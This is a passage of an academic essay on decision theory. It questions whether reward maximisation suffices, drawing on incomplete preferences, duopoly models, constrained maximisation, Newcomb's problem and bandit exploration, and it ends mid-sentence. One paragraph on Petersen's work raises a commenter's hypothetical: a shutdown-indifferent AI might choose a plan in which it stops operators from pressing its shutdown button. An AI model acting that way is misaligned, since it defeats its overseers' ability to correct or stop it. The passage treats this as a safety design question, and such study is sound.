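Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that a single number can't capture the trade-offs that intelligent agents have to make. They propose rewards with a separate number for each goal.

Suppose a taxi can take three routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and the third scores 4 for both. However we divide the weight between speed and comfort, at least one of the first two routes is worth 5 or more, and the third is worth only 4. No weighted sum selects the third route, although a passenger could reasonably prefer a tolerable ride to one that is either very slow or very uncomfortable.

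This is a good objection to weighted sums, but we can combine the two scores into a single number in other ways. If we multiply them, the balanced route gets 16 and the others get 0. Vamplew and colleagues themselves describe an agent with several goals as maximising a utility that reflects how it trades them off. As with the driver, the reward may have to depend on running totals if each trip has many steps.

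Some rankings can't be described as maximising a single number. Suppose someone always chooses the safer trip and considers speed only to break ties, and that safety and speed can each take any value from 0 to 1. A utility scale for these trips would need a separate interval for each level of safety, running from the utility of the slowest trip at that level to the utility of the fastest. These intervals couldn't overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more levels of safety than fractions, so no such scale exists.

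Her preferences violate the continuity axiom. Its defenders can reply that hardly anyone has such preferences, since someone who accepted no extra danger for any gain in speed would rarely travel. We can also keep the preferences and drop the axiom. Bowling and colleagues report that Melvin Hausner did this in 1953 and obtained a utility with several components instead of one.

Constraints are another way to handle several goals, and they can conflict with independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible per trip but can't let its average delay exceed 10 minutes.

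| Route | Earnings per trip | Average delay in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 16 |
| C | 10 | 2 |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But if it uses C for half its trips, using B for the rest earns 20 with a delay of 9 minutes, while using A for the rest earns 15 with a delay of 6. The company now prefers B to A, which violates independence.

It could try replacing the limit with a charge for each minute of delay. Its best plan under the limit is to use B for four trips in seven and C for the rest, which earns about 21.4 with an average delay of exactly 10 minutes. This plan maximises earnings minus charges only if B and C are equally good, which happens at a charge of about 1.43 per minute. At that charge the plan is optimal, but so is using B for every trip, which breaks the limit.

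Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. This is consistent with their theorem, but it means the reward hypothesis doesn't cover a common and sensible way to state what one wants.

Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument. An agent that learns about speed and comfort separately can adapt almost immediately when a passenger's priorities change, whereas one that has seen only a combined score may have to learn again. This is a good reason to record the goals separately, even if the agent combines them each time it makes a decision.

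### Incomplete preferences

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* asks how anyone could measure breakfast and a walk on the beach on the same scale. The completeness axiom requires people to rank any two such things or be indifferent between them.

Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once we add a dollar to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album may still have none when we add a dollar to the egg. If a small improvement to one option doesn't make her prefer it, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

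This inference depends on assumptions about rationality. She might be indifferent between the album and the egg, whether or not the egg comes with the dollar, while preferring the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. Her preferences would then be complete but not transitive. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness, and suggests that the tests may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the preferences are complete.

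We can model a preferential gap with more than one utility function. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms replaces a single expected utility with a set. Suppose one function gives the egg 10 and the album 8, another gives them 8 and 10, and a dollar adds 0.1 in both. If she prefers one thing to another exactly when both functions rank it higher, she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone but can't rank either against the album.

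Gaps appear to leave her open to a money pump that Ruth Chang suggested. She starts with the egg and a dollar, trades them for the album, and then trades the album for the egg alone. Her preferences permit both trades, and she ends up with a dollar less. Unlike the coffee drinker's preferences, hers don't require her to make either trade.

Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar together, she won't accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album. He argues that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can look ahead.

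Suppose an agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. Her policy excludes Y because it is worse than X, but Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so both options are worse than the one she gave up. If she had foreseen this, she would have kept X. If she didn't know what was coming, she might regret giving up X, but so might someone with complete preferences.

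Gustafsson also uses money pumps to defend completeness. This matters because, as Thornley notes, his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences.

Sami Petersen extended Thornley's approach in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His rule considers the plans that are acceptable now and excludes any that were previously worse than another of those plans. He proves that someone who follows it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Some of his results require that the chances of events don't depend on what the person plans to do afterwards. Avoiding sure loss therefore doesn't require complete preferences.

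But it may not be the only reasonable requirement. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left-hand box. However the coin lands, she has no preference between the boxes' contents, so choosing the right-hand box doesn't seem to be a mistake. But both boxes give her the same chances of the egg and the album, and the left-hand one always adds a dollar. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that in such cases she is rationally required to prefer the box with the extra dollar. She can do so without completing her preferences, since both of her utility functions give that box a higher expected value.

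### Whether the gaps survive

Critics reply that someone who avoids money pumps in this way ends up acting as if her preferences were complete. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, she always chooses the album over the egg alone, as if she preferred it. Petersen calls this concern "trammelling".

He argues that her gaps remain because she could have picked any of several acceptable plans at the start. He compares her to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay.

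Petersen accepts that if options she hadn't foreseen appear later, her earlier choices can force her to favour one thing over another that she can't rank against it. But he proves a limit on this under certain assumptions, including that no chance events occur. If her options fall into groups that she can rank internally but not against one another, she is always free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups. The egg with the dollar and the egg alone form one group, and the album forms another. She must refuse the egg alone after giving up the egg with the dollar, but she was originally free to choose either the egg with the dollar or the album.

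A commenter on Petersen's post thinks this only moves the problem to the start, because once the person picks a plan, they behave like someone with complete preferences that fit it. The commenter's example is Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to design an AI system that doesn't resist being shut down. If the system can't rank having its shutdown button pressed against not having it pressed, it might still pick a plan in which nobody presses the button and then stop its operators from doing so. Petersen replies that it matters which plans were permissible at the start, because that is a test of whether the system has a gap.

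The critic is right that a single course of behaviour may not reveal a preferential gap. In one fully planned problem, we can often describe the person as maximising a weighted average of her utility functions, by the same geometric argument we used to find a prior for each admissible rule. But the weights may change from one problem to the next. If she faces the choice between the egg and the album many times from a fresh start, she may sometimes choose each. An indifferent maximiser could do that too, but if we added a dollar to the egg, the maximiser would choose it every time, while someone with a preferential gap might still sometimes choose the album.

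## When others react to how a player decides

The cases below have a single quantity to maximise, unlike cases of incomplete preferences. It is usually money, and everyone agrees on how to count it. A person who always picks the act with the highest expected reward can still earn less than someone who doesn't, because other people respond to how she decides.

### A firm that overvalues its sales

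Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make without seeing the other's decision. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. If they make x and y units, the first firm's profit is

x(12 − x − y).

For a given y, the factors x and 12 − x − y add up to 12 − y, so their product is largest when they are equal, at x = (12 − y)/2. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 4 units, because these are the only outputs at which each firm's choice is best given the other's. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. The price is 4, and each firm earns 16.

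Now suppose the first firm's manager values each unit sold at 3 above the profit on it, perhaps because she likes running a large business, and the rival knows this. She chooses as if the price were 15 − x − y, so she makes (15 − y)/2 units, while the rival still makes (12 − x)/2. Both are true when she makes 6 units and the rival makes 3. The price is 3, so her firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

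Her firm therefore earns more profit than it would under a manager who cared only about profit. It would earn even more, 20.25, if she made 4.5 units instead of 6 while the rival still made 3. But the rival makes only 3 because it expects her to make 6, and it would make 4 if it expected her to maximise profit.

If she adds t to the value of each unit, her firm's profit is (4 + 2t/3)(4 − t/3), which is largest when t = 3. If the rival also adds an amount, s, her best choice of t is (12 − s)/4, so when both firms choose strategically, each adds 2.4.

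| Added by first firm | Added by second firm | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 10.24 | 17.92 |

Both firms now earn less than they would if both maximised profit. If either firm alone went back to maximising profit, its profit would fall to 10.24. Each would earn 18 if both undervalued their sales by 3, but either could then gain by valuing its sales more.

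### Why small distortions usually pay

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved a result similar to the duopoly one for almost every game in which players choose from a continuous range of actions. In their model, a player maximises her true payoff plus a distortion. The distortion's size and sign depend on a number t, and it is zero when t = 0. For example, she might add t times her opponent's payoff, which makes her altruistic if t is positive and spiteful if t is negative. For almost every combination of game and type of distortion, some nonzero t gives her a higher true payoff than t = 0 would against an opponent who maximises his own true payoff.

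This is because a small distortion changes both her own action and her opponent's response, and both affect her payoff. At t = 0 her action is already the best reply to her opponent's, so her payoff is flat there and a small change in her action barely affects it. Her payoff usually isn't flat in her opponent's action, so a small change in that action has a much larger effect.

With t = 0.3, for instance, the first firm makes 4.2 units and the rival makes 3.9. If the rival had stayed at 4, the first firm would have lost 0.04. But the rival's cutback raises the price of each unit by 0.1, which adds 0.42 to the first firm's profit on 4.2 units, so it gains 0.38 overall. With t = 0.03, the loss is a hundredth as large, but the gain from the cutback is about a tenth as large.

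The gain may require a negative t instead of a positive one. It is absent only if the opponent doesn't react or the reaction makes no difference to the player, as when two firms sell unrelated products. Among smooth games, these are coincidences that a slight change in the payoffs would remove, which is why the theorem covers "almost every" game. The theorem doesn't imply that the gain is large, or that most decisions people face are of this kind; a person's preferences about carrying an umbrella, for example, don't affect the weather.

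Heifetz and colleagues also conclude that a population can't settle down to pure payoff maximisers through evolution. Suppose players with higher true payoffs become more common, because they have more children, attract imitators or run firms that grow. If nearly everyone maximised their true payoff, some slightly distorted players would earn more and spread. For a duopoly like ours but with imperfect substitutes, the paper gives a formula for the distortion on which the population settles. Extended to identical products, the formula gives the same 2.4.

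The proof doesn't cover games with finitely many actions, where a slight distortion may not change any choice. It also excludes equilibria at the edge of the range of actions, such as one in which a firm is already working at full capacity. Above all, the main theorem assumes that players can observe each other's preferences.

### When nobody can see the preferences

If the rival can't see that the first firm's manager overvalues sales, it has no reason to cut its output. If it takes her for an ordinary profit maximiser, it makes 4 units. She then makes (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5, the price is 2.5, and her firm earns 13.75 instead of the 16 it would earn if she maximised profit.

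In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) found that pursuing one's own material payoff is globally stable in a large set of environments when players can't observe each other's preferences, but may be unstable when they can. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) reached a related conclusion for games with finitely many actions. According to Alger and Weibull's summary in *Homo Moralis* (2012), they found that stable populations play a Nash equilibrium of the material payoffs if preferences are private and people meet at random.

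Partial information can be enough to restore the advantage. Heifetz and colleagues showed that distortions survive in their duopoly if each firm sees the other's preference with a limited random error. Dekel and colleagues found that some equilibria can become unstable even if players only rarely get a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that signal quality matters too. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player would do worse by changing action alone, is stable no matter how often players receive it.

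Businesses can try to make a preference visible by putting it in a contract. An owner who wants profit can hire a manager who wants sales, and Heifetz and colleagues note that, by their theorem, such delegation is beneficial in almost every strategic interaction. But the rival has to believe that the contract will last. It won't settle on 3 units if it suspects that the owner could then secretly tell the manager to make 4.5 and earn 20.25.

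Even a visible preference may not change what a rival does. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that earlier models assume players always respond optimally to the preferences they observe, which lets others exploit them. In our duopoly, a rival that visibly commits to making 4 units earns 10 against the sales-loving manager, who then makes 5.5. A rival that adapts to her earns only 9. Once the model allows such fixed actions, altruistic or spiteful preferences are no longer the only stable result. If thinking also carries a penalty, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the ordinary equilibrium action without thinking. Over many different games, however, keeping a separate fixed action for each carries a large penalty too, and altruism or spite can return in the paper's simulations.

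Visible preferences can also lead to cooperation, through what biologists and economists call a secret handshake. Suppose every firm makes 4.8 units, as when both add 2.4. A few new firms could make 4.8 against the others and earn 11.52, but make 3 against their own kind and earn 18, so they would spread. Dekel and colleagues used this argument to show that, if players can have any preferences and can observe each other's, only efficient behaviour can be stable. The 11.52 outcome therefore depends on limiting the kinds of preference that can arise.

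### When like meets like

Alger and Weibull found that payoff maximisers can lose ground even when preferences are private, if people with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance. They may do so because they are relatives, neighbours or members of the same religion.

Suppose nearly all firms maximise profit and make 4 units, while a small group makes 3.5. Nobody can see which firms belong to the group, but its members face each other half the time. A member earns 3.5 × 4.5 = 15.75 against a profit maximiser and 3.5 × 5 = 17.5 against another member, an average of about 16.6. The profit maximisers earn 16, so the group grows.

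In general, the stable preference is a weighted average of the player's own payoff and the payoff she would get if everyone acted as she does. The weight on the second payoff equals an index of how strongly players tend to meet their own type, which is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if each type meets only itself. When the index is ½, as in the example, the stable output is about 3.4 units and each firm earns about 17.6.

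The group's average advantage doesn't make restraint the most profitable choice for any one member. The firms a member meets make 3.75 units on average. If it alone switched to making 4.125 units, and those firms stayed the same, it would earn about 17.0 instead of 16.6. Restraint goes with high profit here because firms that hold back tend to meet others that do. Whether such a correlation gives a firm a reason to hold back is the central question in Newcomb's problem, discussed below.

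### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier used a similar argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to defend keeping one's agreements. Suppose two people agree to cooperate, and each then decides privately whether to do so. Each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two people who maximise their own payoff therefore get 1/3 each.

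Gauthier calls someone who always takes the more rewarding act a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, and defects against everyone else. Which disposition earns more depends on three numbers:

- r, the share of constrained maximisers in the population;
- p, the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate;
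- q, the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and is exploited.

Everyone who meets without cooperation or exploitation gets 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains a further 1/3 when she cooperates with another, and loses 1/3 when someone exploits her, so she expects

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 when he exploits someone, so he expects

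1/3 + 2rq/3.

The first amount is larger when rp > (1 − r)q + 2rq. If we divide both sides by rq, the condition becomes

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

If half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 3, so mutual recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, constrained maximisers expect about 0.43 and straightforward ones 0.40. But with p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, constrained maximisers expect only about 0.38 and straightforward ones 0.43. The required ratio rises to 11 if only a tenth of the population is constrained, and falls towards 2 as the constrained share approaches 100%.

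For any payoff c from cooperation and d from mutual defection, the same steps give

p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d) + [(1 − r)/r] × d/(c − d).

So constraint is harder to sustain when cooperation is only slightly better than mutual defection. If nobody can tell the two types apart, p equals q and the condition fails, since the right-hand side is always above 1. The condition already allows for the possibility that the most profitable disposition is to look constrained while planning to defect, because better imposters mean a higher q.

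The main objection is that a profitable disposition can lead to unprofitable acts. Once two constrained maximisers have recognised each other, either could get 1 by defecting but gets only 2/3 by cooperating. Derek Parfit pressed this point with a case adapted from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to hurt a man's family unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational.

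Gauthier replied that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit's case counts against that as a general principle, although cooperating with a trustworthy partner seems far more reasonable than the drugged man's behaviour. The difference may be that cooperation benefits both parties, or that most people value keeping their word for its own sake. If the second explanation is right, the payoffs of 1 and 2/3 leave out something the player cares about. If the payoffs include everything she cares about, Gauthier needs to explain why a past advantage should outweigh a present loss. McClennen needs to explain the same thing about his resolute chooser, who sticks to a plan she would now rather abandon.

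### Newcomb's problem

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner reacts to a player's disposition before the player acts. Newcomb's problem isolates that feature by replacing the partner with a predictor. Robert Nozick introduced the problem to philosophers in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb.

A woman can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Yesterday a predictor that is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, forecast her choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

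| Choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Expected reward, given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, she uses the probability of each state given her choice. If she takes one box, the probability that it is full is 0.99, and she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, that probability is 0.01, and she expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. By this calculation she should take one box, and the same holds whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

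Causal decision theory counts only what the player's choice can cause, and her choice can't change whether the money is already in the box. If she gives probability q to the box being full, taking it alone has an expected value of $1,000,000q and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every q.

This is the dominance argument from the doctor's choice of drugs, and we should apply it with the same care. A student could argue that she should skip revision because she will have had a free evening whether she passes or fails. The argument is bad because revising affects whether she passes. Causal theorists accept this and apply dominance only to states that the choice can't influence, such as the contents of the box.

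Both theories maximise expected reward but use different probabilities to calculate it, so Newcomb's problem is partly a dispute between maximisers about what "expected reward" means. In the problems considered earlier, the two kinds of probability are usually the same. For example, the umbrella carrier learns nothing about the weather from deciding to leave her umbrella at home.

Evidential theory also faces an awkward case. Suppose a gene causes a serious disease and also makes people fond of chewing gum, while the gum itself is harmless. Gum chewers are then more likely to get the disease, so evidential theory seems to favour giving up gum, even though doing so wouldn't protect anyone. Some evidential theorists reply that a person who notices her craving for gum already has evidence that she carries the gene, and that whether she then chews adds no further evidence. This reply works if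 the gene acts only through cravings she can notice. It is less clear that someone facing the predictor has similar evidence about herself.

People who take one box ask those who take both why they aren't rich. David Lewis answered in *'Why Ain'cha Rich?'* (1981) that the predictor rewards irrationality. On his view, people who take both boxes never had a chance at the million, because the opaque box was almost always empty by the time they chose. They took all the money available to them, while people who took one box left $1,000 behind.

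Lewis's reply is right about the choice each person faces. Among people with a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people with an empty box. But "rewards irrationality" isn't a neutral description. The predictor responds to what people will do, whatever their reasons, so someone who takes one box because she dislikes transparent boxes also gets the million. Newcomb's problem also differs in this way from problems built to punish a particular rule.

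The causal maximiser agrees with her opponents that, before the prediction, it would have been worth paying up to $979,000 for a reliable way of making herself take only one box, because her decision could still affect what the predictor put in the box. So two people can agree on all the facts, and even on which kind of person it is more profitable to be, and still disagree about what she should do once the boxes are in front of her.

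### Copying whoever did better

The next rival to maximisation, imitating the best, takes hardly any calculation. A player starts with some action and keeps it until her opponent earns strictly more in a round, then copies the action her opponent used. The idea for *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) came from an experiment in which people played a duopoly against computers with different learning rules. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that imitated.

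Duersch and colleagues asked how far ahead of an imitator an opponent could get over endless rounds. They assumed the toughest opponent, who knows what the imitator will do, never makes a mistake, and cares only about the total difference between the two players' payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, she wins every round. If the imitator starts with rock, she plays paper, then scissors, then rock, and so on. They proved that in two-player games with finitely many actions, where both players have the same options and payoffs, her lead can grow without limit only if the game contains a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which every action loses to another.

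Our duopoly has no such cycle. If the opponent makes x units and the imitator makes y, the opponent's lead for that round is

x(12 − x − y) − y(12 − x − y) = (12x − x²) − (12y − y²).

We can call 12x − x² the height of output x. The opponent gets ahead in a round only by choosing a greater height than the imitator's, and the imitator then moves up to the same height. The opponent's leads therefore add up to no more than the imitator's total climb. The greatest height is 36, at x = 6, so an imitator who starts at 4 units, with a height of 32, can never fall more than 4 behind in total, and one who starts at 0 can never fall more than 36 behind. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) proved in *Once Beaten, Never Again* that, in a class of games that includes Cournot duopoly, the imitator never falls behind by more in total than the largest possible difference between the players in a single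 round.

Being hard to beat in this sense is different from earning a lot. If the imitator starts by making 4 units, an opponent can get 4 ahead by making 6, which earns her 12 while the imitator earns 8. In the next round the imitator also makes 6, the price falls to 0, and neither earns anything from then on. An opponent who wanted profit would make 4 units in every round, and both would earn 16 each time. She wouldn't get ahead of the imitator, but she would earn far more over time than the opponent who made 6.

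Imitators can also do badly against each other. Duersch and colleagues cite Fernando Vega-Redondo's result that a market of imitators who occasionally make small mistakes ends up at the competitive output. In our market that means a price of 0, because whenever the price is above 0, a firm that produces slightly more than its rival also earns more, even as both firms' profits fall.

The theorem also depends on there being only two players. Duersch and colleagues describe a market with three firms, where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. Two cooperating firms first make 22.5 units each while the imitator makes none, and each earns 1,012.5. The imitator copies them. One of the two then makes 68 units and the other makes none. This pushes the price below cost, so the idle firm does best and the imitator copies it. The cycle then repeats, and the imitator loses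 a little each time.

Imitation doesn't earn more expected reward than maximisation, but it limits how far an opponent can get ahead. All the player needs to know about the payoffs is who did better in the last round. This makes imitation useful to someone who is competing for rank and can't work out a best reply, as long as she has only one opponent.

### Minimising regret across many games

Results about a single game don't show whether a rule does well across many games. In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) compared several rules on randomly generated games in which two players each choose between the same two actions. They report that minimising regret can outperform maximising payoff.

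In the following game, each player gets more from A if the other also chooses A.

| Her choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 7 |

If she chooses B and the other player chooses A, she gets 3 when she could have had 10, so her regret is 7. If she chooses A, her regret is at most 1. A player who minimises her largest regret therefore chooses A, while one who looks only at worst cases chooses B, because B guarantees 3 and A guarantees only 2. When two regret minimisers play each other they get 10 each, while two worst-case players get 3 each.

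Galeazzi and Franke proved that regret minimisers drive out players who maximise their worst-case payoff, as well as altruistic and competitive players who choose by worst cases. They count players who maximise their worst-case payoff as "payoff maximisers" because they assume that people without definite beliefs choose the safest option. The proof therefore shows that minimising regret does better than maximising the worst-case payoff for players who have no probabilities.

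The simulation also included players who maximise expected payoff and think the other player is equally likely to choose either action. A regret minimiser among such players averaged 6.636 per game, while those players averaged 6.634 against each other. This gap can't reflect a real advantage, because the two rules always make the same choice in these games. Suppose action A is better than action B by u if the other player chooses A, and worse by v if the other player chooses B. The largest regret is v for A and u for B, so the regret minimiser picks A when u > v. The maximiser expects A to be better by u/2 − v/2, so she also picks A when u > v. If one action is at least as good in both cases, both players choose it. The difference must come from the simulation, for instance from how ties were broken.

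Someone who does have probabilities can minimise expected regret or maximise expected payoff and get the same answer, as Galeazzi and Franke note. Her expected regret is the expected payoff of the best choice in hindsight minus the expected payoff of her own choice. The first part doesn't depend on what she chooses, so minimising the difference means maximising her own expected payoff. Minimising the largest regret can lead to different choices when there are three or more actions. In games with two actions, it is equivalent to maximising expected payoff with even probabilities, although the rule doesn't state any probabilities.

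### Acts or dispositions

A common reply to cases like the duopoly, constrained maximisation and Newcomb's problem is that the winner does maximise reward, but by choosing among dispositions or policies instead of acts. On this view, the manager's fondness for sales is the preference that maximises profit, the constrained maximiser has the disposition with the higher expected payoff, and someone who takes one box follows the policy that earns $990,000.

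The reply is correct about the standard, since we ranked the dispositions by expected reward in each case. It also explains why the inclusion argument fails here. That argument assumed that rewards depend only on what people do, but here they also depend on what a rival expects. If an ordinary profit maximiser makes 6 units without warning, her rival makes 4 and her firm earns 12. To earn the 18, she has to be someone the rival expects to make 6.

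Sometimes a maximiser can arrange this with an ordinary act. The owner can hire the manager in public before the rival decides, and the causal maximiser can pay to bind herself before the prediction. If we include such acts among the maximiser's options, she chooses them, and the alternative rule loses its advantage without any change to maximisation.

The reply is harder to defend when the chance to commit has passed or never existed. In a Markov decision process, nothing reacts to the policy itself, so the best policy never prescribes an act that is worse than another when the time comes to act. In the duopoly, the rival's output depends on the policy it expects the firm to follow. The best policy can then prescribe an act that earns less than another, such as making 6 units when 4.5 would earn 2.25 more. Testing one deviation at a time no longer finds the best policy, because the rival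 would change its output if it expected the firm to deviate.

So maximising over acts and maximising over dispositions lead to different choices in the same situation, and calling both reward maximisation doesn't make them compatible. Anyone who says that the constrained maximiser is maximising reward has to say whether a player should cooperate when defecting would bring more reward. If they say yes, they have given up the rule of always taking the act with the highest expected reward. If they say no, they can't credit that rule with the constrained maximiser's success.

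Choosing dispositions strategically can also lower profits. A firm earns more by choosing its manager's preferences strategically, whichever kind of rival it faces, but when two firms both do this they earn 11.52 each, compared with 16 each if both simply maximise profit. The most profitable disposition depends on the dispositions of others, so a firm can't identify it without knowing who else is in the market.

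Others may also react to how someone chose her disposition. Suppose a rival gives way to managers who have always loved sales, but visibly commits to producing 4 units against any firm that hired such a manager to make the rival give way. A firm that chose its manager strategically then earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned by maximising profit. The firm would need to choose among ways of choosing managers, and another rival could react to that choice too.

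A defender of reward maximisation can describe any winner as a reward maximiser if she waits to see who wins and then decides whether the theory applies to acts, dispositions or something higher. If she names the level beforehand, her claim can be tested against cases. For example, if she names dispositions, a player in Newcomb's problem who never had a chance to bind herself would have to leave the $1,000 on the table even though the boxes are already filled. A causal decision theorist would call that a mistake.

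## When the quantity being maximised is only an estimate

In the duopoly and in Newcomb's problem, the players knew what each outcome was worth. Most people have to rely on estimates, and choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong, as it did for the gambler with the two slot machines.

### Giving up too early

Suppose option A always pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. A player knows what A pays but nothing about B. She tries B first, and from then on takes whichever option has the higher average so far, choosing B if they tie. B pays 0.6 per round on average, so it would be best to play it every time, but with probability 2/3 she eventually abandons it for ever.

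To derive this, we can count B's wins minus its losses. Her average for B falls below 0.5 exactly when losses outnumber wins, so she leaves B the first time the count reaches −1. Let x be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.4 her first try is a loss, and she leaves immediately. With probability 0.6 it is a win, and the count then has to fall by one twice. Each fall has probability x, because the chances ahead are the same whatever the count is. So

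x = 0.4 + 0.6x²,

which has the solutions 2/3 and 1. We can rule out 1 by looking at the probability that she leaves within n tries. It is 0.4 for one try. If it is at most 2/3 for n tries, then for n + 1 tries it is at most 0.4 + 0.6 × (2/3)² = 2/3. It therefore never exceeds 2/3, and x = 2/3.

Once she leaves B, she gets no more results from it, so its average stays below 0.5 and she never goes back. In the long run she earns 0.5 per round with probability 2/3 and 0.6 with probability 1/3, an average of about 0.533. Someone who chose by tossing a fair coin every round would average 0.55.

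The procedure corrects her estimate of B only when early luck makes B look too good, because she then keeps playing it. If early luck makes B look too bad, she stops playing it and never discovers the error. Playing B 100 times before choosing an option for good would cut her chance of wrongly rejecting it to about 1.7%. But if B really paid only 40% of the time, those 100 rounds would cost her 10 on average.

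### Exploration rules

Trying an option to learn about it is called exploration. The simplest exploration rule picks an option at random in a fixed share of rounds, say 10%, and picks the option with the highest average in the rest. The player then never gives up on B, but she also keeps choosing A in at least 5% of rounds. She loses 0.1 in each of those rounds, or about 5,000 over a million rounds.

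She can do better by exploring less as she learns more. The upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options she has tried less, and it grows slowly until she tries the option again. Thompson sampling instead draws a plausible value for each option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest value. If she thinks an option has a 10% chance of being the best, she chooses it with 10% probability.

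In these problems, regret is the total shortfall from always playing the best option. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no rule can avoid it. Suppose A is now uncertain too, and pays 1 half the time and otherwise nothing. They showed that any rule that does well on every problem of this kind must try the worse option at least about

ln T / d

times in T rounds, when T is large. Here d measures how much each try of the worse option tells the player about whether it could be as good as the better one. For payoff probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6,

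d = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

In a million rounds, she must therefore play A about 680 times, which costs her about 68.

The proof compares the actual world with another in which A pays slightly more than 60% of the time and is the better option. She can tell the two worlds apart only by trying A. After n tries, results typical of the actual world still turn up in the other one with probability of about e^(−dn). If she makes only half as many tries as the bound requires, that probability is about 1/√T. In the other world she would have roughly that chance of wrongly settling on B and losing an amount proportional to T, so her expected loss there would be proportional to √T. Lai and Robbins count a rule as doing well only if its regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem, so her rule doesn't meet their standard.

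The proof depends on this condition. The rule "always play B" has no regret when B is better, and the condition excludes it only because it does very badly when A is better.

A different bound covers the worst case for a fixed number of rounds. Telling apart two options whose average payoffs differ by g takes about 1/g² tries. If they differ by 1/√T, then T rounds are barely enough, so any rule picks the wrong option in a substantial share of rounds and loses a fixed fraction of T × 1/√T = √T. For K options and at least K rounds, Peter Auer and colleagues proved in 2002 that every rule has expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some problem. With ten options and a million rounds, this lower bound is about 158.

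Some known exploration rules guarantee regret of at most a constant times √(KT) on every problem. No rule can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor.

### Maximising over all the rounds

The player who gave up on B maximised her estimated reward for the next round. A player with a correct prior who maximises her expected reward over all the rounds will explore too. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that B always pays 1 and a 60% chance that it never pays. Her expected reward in the next round is 0.4 from B and 0.5 from A. But if she has ten rounds, tries B once and then plays whichever option is better, she expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 × 0.5 = 6.7, compared with 5 from always playing A. With only one round left, she would play A.

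John Gittins and David Jones showed in the 1970s that, for problems with independent options and discounted rewards, the best policy is to calculate an index for each option and choose the option with the highest index. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2018), in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, note that people can rarely calculate these indices explicitly. Exploration rules are useful partly because they are much easier to follow than the best policy.

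Rosenberg and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a maximiser explores. Let Δₙ be the expected reward that she gives up at step n by not taking the option that looks best for that step alone. Under an optimal policy with discount factor γ,

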